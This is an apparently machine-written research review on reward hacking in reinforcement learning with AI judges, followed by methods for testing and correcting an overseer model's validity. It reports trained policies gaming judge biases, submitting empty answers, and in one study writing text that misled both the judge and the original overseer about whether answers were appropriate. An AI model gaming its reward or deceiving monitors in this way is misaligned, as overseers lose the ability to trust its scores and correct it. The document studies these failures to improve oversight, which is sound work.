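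Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how soon exploitation begins. They had one AI judge score outputs normally and a second add a bonus if an output had a certain feature: particular words, words of blessing, praise for itself, or a particular format. They tested each of the four features on an instruction-following task and a healthcare task. A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bonus in six of these eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

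On the instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. During the first 60 steps, outputs with the particular words did slightly better on the task than other outputs, but outputs with self-praise did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning made the words more common early on, so the policy encountered the bonus sooner. In the two settings without exploitation, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover.

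Exploitation made the policies worse at their tasks. The untrained policy scored 42.8 on a healthcare benchmark. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Researchers deliberately added the errors in these experiments, but Gupta and Joshi also describe policies that exploited errors nobody had added. In one study, an AI judge tended to accept outputs that opened like the start of a line of reasoning. By the end of training, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of such an opening. In another study, five of ten training runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers.

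Some systematic errors did much less harm. In one study, incomplete tests for computer programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points without noticeably changing the policy's accuracy on better tests. Over 800 steps, the policy did not learn to produce more of the faulty programs that these tests accepted. In another study, researchers replaced the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

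The review concludes that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### When the overseer shares the weakness

These experiments used a checker with known errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models of an overseer and then trained policies against those models. The overseer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that scored answers to users' requests from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. Most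 of the judges that reasoned first had also learned from the overseer's written reasoning.

The researchers then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the original overseer scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the highest possible score from the training judge. The overseer's scores rose at first and then fell, which showed that the policies were exploiting the training judge. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

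The overseer's scores kept rising too when the judges were 4- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on its high-effort reasoning, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the policies trained with these judges, they found it was no longer doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge about whether its answer was appropriate, and the same text misled the overseer. They rewrote the overseer's instructions several times to warn it about this strategy, without success.

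The judges' agreement with the overseer would not have predicted these results. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on answers the judges had not seen in training.

| Judge | Agreement with the overseer | Overseer's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Scores eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with checklists written by the overseer | 89.72 | Scores eventually fell |
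| 4B, reasoning learned from the overseer | 85.94 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the overseer | 89.34 | Scores kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the overseer's scores | 85.10 | Scores did not stay high |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the overseer more than the 4B judge that had learned the overseer's reasoning did, but the overseer's scores fell for policies trained against the 14B judge and not for those trained against that 4B judge. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point of agreement but had very different effects. Agreement was measured on ordinary answers written before training, and the policies later produced answers unlike any of those.

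Researchers often treat a growing gap between the training judge's scores and the overseer's as a sign of exploitation. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, described this pattern, and Liu and colleagues based their experiment on that paper. Both scores contain the overseer's systematic error $b$, so it cancels in the gap, as it does in a test on her held-out labels. The gap therefore shows only the error $e$ from the model's imperfect fit.

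If a policy exploits the model's own error $e$, the gap between the model's score and the overseer's score grows. If it exploits the error $b$ that the model learned from the overseer, both scores rise and the gap doesn't change. Making the model a more faithful copy of the overseer reduces $e$ and leaves $b$ in place, so exploitation may become less frequent but also harder to detect.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from a different model family, which is less likely to share its errors. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a growing gap between their scores, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. That holds for a bias that applies equally to every output, but a preference for confident answers raises a judge's average score more as the policy writes more of them. If both judges have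 that preference, both averages will rise.

One interpretation of Liu and colleagues' results is that the judge picked up more of the overseer's weaknesses by learning its reasoning, so policies that exploited the judge also misled the overseer. Comparing the two 4B judges supports this, since both reasoned in writing but only one had learned its reasoning from the overseer.

But the results have other possible explanations. Judges that reasoned at greater length may have been harder to mislead with crude methods, leaving only strategies that also worked on a strong model. When Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning from the same overseer, the overseer gave the resulting policies lower scores, and the judge with the shortest reasoning led to the most severe exploitation. Judge size mattered too, as policies trained against a 1.7B judge that had learned the overseer's reasoning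 still lost points with the overseer towards the end, though fewer than those trained against a 1.7B judge without reasoning.

The weakness may also be common to many language models. GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges, preferred one policy's creative writing to a standard competitor's about 90% of the time. This put the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, ahead of Gemini 2.5 on that part of the benchmark. If unrelated judges can be misled in the same way, the 4B judge may not have learned its weakness from gpt-oss-120b. To test this, researchers could train otherwise similar judges on different overseers' reasoning, train a policy against each judge, and check whether each policy misleads its own judge's overseer more than the other overseers.

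## How to test and correct an overseer model's validity

The policies that learned to mislead copies of gpt-oss-120b also misled gpt-oss-120b itself, so comparing the copies with the original could not have exposed the problem. A test of validity needs information from outside the overseer, such as correct labels, an edit with a known effect on quality, or a second overseer with different weaknesses.

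### Labels from outside the overseer

The most direct test compares the model's verdicts with an independent criterion. The sources of such labels differ in the errors they can reveal.

| Source of labels | Example | Errors it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | A history book, a proof checker, tests for a program | Wrong verdicts on questions with a checkable answer | No help with tone, clarity or usefulness |
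| Later outcomes | Whether a program failed after release | Errors that nobody could see at the time | Slow to arrive and often incomplete |
| Experts with more time or information | A historian who may look up the date | Errors that come from haste or ignorance | Experts may share the overseer's tastes |

Outcome data are often incomplete because the judge's verdict determines which outcomes anyone observes. If a company releases only the programs its judge approves, it learns how many of those fail but not how many good programs the judge rejected.

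Suppose an expert labels 200 randomly chosen items and finds that the model's verdict is wrong on 40 of them. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

so the true rate is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 labels.

This estimate does not show which feature causes the errors. Even if all 40 wrong verdicts concern confident answers, those answers may also be longer and contain fewer caveats. If the company tests 100 features unrelated to the errors at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to be linked to them by chance. The effects of rare features are even harder to determine. If 10 of the 200 answers contain a table and the model is wrong on five of them, its error rate on answers with tables could be from about 20% to 80%.

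The expert makes mistakes too. If she mislabels a random 5% of items, a model with a true error rate of 20% will appear to have an error rate of $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 23\%$. Labeling more items won't correct this. If she tends to make the same mistakes as the model, its measured error rate will be too low.

A model can also agree with good labels for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on surface features of answers, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On four public sets of paired answers, the classifiers picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. Some of this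 accuracy may be legitimate, since an answer can be longer because it is more complete. But a developer who reports how often a model agrees with a set of labels should also report how often a rule based on length agrees with them.

### Paired edits

Most tests that edit one feature of an answer, or swap the order of two answers, check that the verdict stays the same when it should. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must also change its verdict when an edit alters the quality being measured. With $J(x)$ for the verdict on an item and $Tx$ for the item after an edit, they define

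$$S = P\big[J(x) = J(Tx)\big] \text{ for edits that leave the quality unchanged}$$

$$R = P\big[J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big] \text{ for edits that alter it}$$

A developer needs both $S$ and $R$. A judge that gives every item the same verdict has a perfect $S$ of 1, because no edit can change its verdict, but its $R$ is 0. The scores would be reversed for a judge that changed its verdict after every edit.

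Chen and colleagues tested one quality, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A language model made small edits to sentences. Some edits widened the claim, for instance by changing "some" to "all", and others made it more certain by removing a hedge or a condition. Control edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order.

Three human annotators then read all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either one claimed more than the evidence supported. The researchers discarded any kind of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. They also discarded individual edits that, according to the majority of annotators, had not had the intended effect. This left 246 edits that should change a judge's verdict and 96 that should not.

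Seven AI judges graded the sentences, and the researchers converted the grades to verdicts with a cut-off that kept each judge's $S$ at 0.90 or above. On average, the judges changed their verdicts on about 5.5% of the harmless edits (mean $S$ = 0.945) but on only 32% of the edits that made a claim too strong (mean $R$ = 0.319). $R$ ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

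Judges were least likely to detect the removal of a hedge ($R$ = 0.210, compared with 0.445 for strengthening a word such as "some"). If the evidence supports only "the drug may reduce pain", judges would give "the drug reduces pain" the same verdict about four times in five. A policy trained against such a judge would gain little by keeping a hedge that the evidence requires, even if the judge did not penalize hedges.

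The figures depend on several choices. A less strict requirement for $S$ would allow a higher $R$. $R$ also counts changes in the wrong direction, so it may overstate how often the judges understood an edit. $S$ may be too high because it leaves out both kinds of control edit that lengthened sentences, and length is a known weakness of judges. The researchers excluded these edits because the annotators disagreed about them. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

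Some of the paper's claims go further than its experiments. The abstract describes a study in four domains, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The abstract also reports as a finding that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on how wide a model's claims are and how certain they sound, but Chen and colleagues later acknowledge that they did not measure this. The conclusion describes a test of whether repeated votes or panels of judges improve $R$, but the appendix lists that test as not yet run. The paper proves that $S$ and $R$ can take any combination of values, but this does not show what voting does to $R$ in practice.

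Developers can also use paired edits to correct a reward model's scores. If the edits show that the model takes two points off for a hedge that deserves no penalty, the developer can add two points to the score of every hedged answer. This works only if the penalty is about the same for all hedged answers.

### Correcting an average with a small labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a judge's average score even when no one knows which features mislead the judge. Statisticians introduced the method in 2023. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) explains it and extends it to more of the tests researchers commonly use.

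Suppose an AI judge approves 84% of 10,000 answers. An expert labels a random 200 of them. The judge approved 85% of those 200, but only 70% were actually good, so it overestimated the share of good answers by 15 points. Subtracting this error from the judge's average on all the answers gives

$$0.84 - (0.85 - 0.70) = 0.69$$

In general, with $f$ for the judge's score and $y$ for the correct one, the estimate is

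$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $n$ the number with labels. The first term contains the judge's average systematic error, and the second subtracts an estimate of it.

The example can also be written as $0.70 + (0.84 - 0.85)$. The expert's labels give the main estimate, 70%, and the judge's scores only adjust it for the sample. The judge approved slightly more of the 200 answers (85%) than of the full 10,000 (84%), which suggests the sample was a little better than average, so the estimate drops by one point.

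The correction makes the result less precise but much more accurate. If the judge wrongly approved 34 of the 200 labelled answers and wrongly rejected 4, the 95% margin of error for the corrected estimate would be about 5.7 points. The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 70% with a margin of 6.4 points. The judge's uncorrected average of 84% has a margin of only 0.7 points, but it is far too high.

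A common refinement gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they predict the labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels, the corrected estimate is worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

labels without a judge. In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.27, so the 200 labels are worth about 272. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2.

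For the correction to work, the labelled items must be a random sample of the data the developer wants to correct, and nobody may have used them to tune the judge. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 200 labels, the judge's error will be smaller on those items than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small.

Even a perfect correction of the average does not fix individual verdicts, because the developer knows that the judge approves too many answers but not which ones. Subtracting 0.15 from every reward would leave training unchanged. The method is useful for measuring whether a policy has improved, but to reward the right outputs, the developer needs to find the features behind the errors or replace the judge's verdicts.

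### False findings at high agreement

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then use its scores to compare two systems. Arawjo simulated such comparisons with biased judges and counted how often a standard test showed a difference between equally good systems. This should happen in 5% of comparisons.

For ratings on a five-point scale, the rate of false findings was highest when judge–human agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to about 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. Arawjo's measures of agreement included *quadratic-weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. For continuous scores, the rate of false findings rose steadily with the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. For two-way verdicts, the rate fell as kappa rose, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

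A more consistent judge can produce more false findings. Suppose two systems are equally good, but a judge favors long answers and so scores one of them 0.1 points higher on average. Each system answers 1,000 questions. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the false difference is about 1.5 standard errors and will be statistically significant about 32% of the time. If less noise in the judge's scores lowers the standard deviation to 1, the same difference is about 2.2 standard errors and will be significant about 61% of the time. The judge's agreement with people also improves because the noise falls, even though the bias stays the same.

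How often this happens with real judges depends on their biases, and some of the biases Arawjo simulated were strong. When the simulated judge had no bias, the rate of false findings stayed at 5% at every level of agreement.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. The judges' average ratings had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings on a sample of 120 essays, 30 per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.00019$), but the scores that trained raters had given to all the essays did not ($p = 0.47$). The judges had overrated essays about being busy and slightly underrated those about distance learning. After their scores were corrected using the 120 human-rated essays, the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.31$).

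Arawjo chose these topics because the trained raters had scored them about equally, so the example does not show how common such mistakes are. Across 300 random selections of the labelled essays, the corrected test found a difference between topics 5% of the time. A researcher who tested only the 120 human ratings would also have avoided most false findings, but the corrected test can detect smaller real differences.

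A bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, new instructions improved a system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge was biased toward longer text and scored the new version 0.08 points lower. Correcting the estimate with 15 labelled items for each version gave a gain of 1.43 points.

### New labels during training

A correction applies only to the outputs that the developer sampled for labelling, and training changes the outputs. Suppose the judge's only error is to approve every output in one misleading style, which makes up 15% of outputs when the expert labels them. The judge approves 84% of outputs, so 69% are good. After further training, the style makes up 40% of outputs and the judge approves 95%. Subtracting the old error of 15 points gives an estimate of 80% good outputs, but the real share has fallen to 55%.

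The developer has to label a fresh random sample of the policy's current outputs, and has to do so more often the faster the policy changes. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted near misses was approving almost every wrong answer within about 50 training steps. At 200 labels every 50 steps, a run of 1,000 steps would need 4,000 labels.

A random sample can miss a new exploit. If 1% of outputs use the exploit, a random sample of 200 labeled outputs will include about two that do. If all the outputs that use it score in the top tenth, 200 labeled outputs from that tenth will include about 20. The developer can use the high-scoring sample to look for exploits but should not use it to correct the average, because it does not represent the lower-scoring outputs.

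The developer can also retrain the overseer model on the new labels, and will then need another sample to test the new version. If the original overseer provides the new labels, retraining can correct errors the model made in imitating her, such as scoring unfamiliar outputs too highly, but it will not correct the dislike of hedges that the model learned from her.

### Several overseers with different weaknesses

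Adding a second overseer can expose errors that only one of the two makes, but averaging their scores does not remove those errors. If one overseer takes off two points for hedges and the other takes off none, hedging still lowers the average by one point, so a policy can raise its score by avoiding hedges.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two AI judges provide a better training signal than one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions. For each question, the judges rated the model's answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should or shouldn't contain.

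Their method, RaRE, uses disagreement in two ways. The first concerns a judge's uncertainty about its own rating. A judge assigns a probability to each possible rating before it outputs one, and RaRE uses these to calculate an average rating and a variance. It then weights each judge by

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

A judge that assigns equal probability to ratings of 2 and 4 has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of one half. If a second judge assigns all its probability to 4, the combined rating is $(0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/1.5 \approx 3.67$ instead of the plain average of 3.5.

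RaRE also accounts for disagreement between judges. In the medical experiments, if the two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than 1.2 points, RaRE gave that answer the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so the answer had no effect on the policy.

The table gives the policies' scores on the English questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The untrained model scored 0.257.

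| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.295 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The full method did better than any of the five single judges in the study, but each half alone did worse than either judge in this pair. With another pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, a plain average scored 0.307, and dropping disputed answers raised the score to 0.347.

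Small changes in the threshold also had large effects. On half of the HealthBench questions, the full method scored 0.365 when it dropped answers with a gap above 1.2 points, and 0.235 when the limit was 1.0. This difference may partly reflect luck in individual training runs, which the reported confidence intervals for HealthBench do not cover. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the researchers trained each policy five times. The gain over the best single judge, from 0.406 to 0.412, was not statistically significant.

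GPT-4o-mini had also graded the HealthBench answers, so Liu and colleagues had a model from a different family, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade them again. RaRE's score fell by less than one point and it stayed in first place, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone lost about three points. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini had overrated some answers because they suited its preferences, an error that shows up only with a different grader.

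RaRE has two weaknesses as a protection against systematic error. It gives more weight to confident judges, and a judge can be confident because it makes the same mistake every time. It also discards disputed answers, even when one judge is right about them. Liu and colleagues warn that biases shared by both judges remain, and that the filter could remove answers in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

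In one such case from their logs, the policy had to answer whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to state that they should not, but the policy wrote that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. DeepSeek applied the rubric correctly, but the filter dropped the answer, so the policy received no penalty for it.

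Across four training runs with these two judges, the filter dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than the other judge had, so the filter mostly removed answers that the stricter judge had rated low.

A developer could instead use the lower of the two ratings, which would have penalised the bone marrow answer but would also have accepted every mistaken objection from the stricter judge. Subtracting each judge's average rating first would remove disagreement that comes only from general strictness. An expert could review the remaining disputes, and the expert's verdicts could serve as rewards. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the filter dropped about 5% of answers to medical questions, or roughly 320 in a training run of 6,400. The disputes would also show the developer where the judges' standards differ.

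### When there is no independent criterion

For qualities such as style or general helpfulness, there may be no expert or outcome that everyone accepts as the standard, but some tests are still possible. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) checked whether AI judges followed their instructions. The judges compared models' answers to 500 difficult user questions from the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, rating correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict.

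If the overall verdict follows from the five ratings, a regression on those ratings should predict it well. The regression left about 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left about 71% unexplained when the model reasoned before answering and around 90% when it did not. A developer who reads the rubric would therefore learn little about what determines DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts.

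But some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion should count for each question's subject, while the regression used the same weights for every question. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to safety in a medical question would look less faithful to the rubric.

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the five criteria measured different things. When they ranked the models by each criterion, the rankings usually correlated at more than 0.93. The judges' five ratings may all have reflected one overall judgment, or the better models may have been better in every respect. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer could make an answer longer without changing its content and check whether only the conciseness rating falls.

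The uncertainty disappeared when the researchers converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, which come from chess and place all competitors on a single scale. The ratings on the five criteria then predicted the overall ranking almost perfectly. A table of Elo ratings can therefore look orderly even when most of the variation in the individual verdicts is unexplained.

These checks can show that a judge isn't following its instructions, but a judge can pass them and still be wrong. For example, the model of the rater who dislikes hedges could give hedged answers low marks for style and then derive its overall verdict perfectly from its five ratings.

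Paired edits don't require a full criterion, because people need to agree only on whether a particular change makes an answer better, worse or no different. But people can disagree even about that. When Chen and colleagues added phrases that explained a term in the sentence, agreement among the three annotators was only 40%, mainly because one of them often thought the explanation changed the claim. The researchers left those sentences out of the results because they had no settled verdict to compare the judges against.
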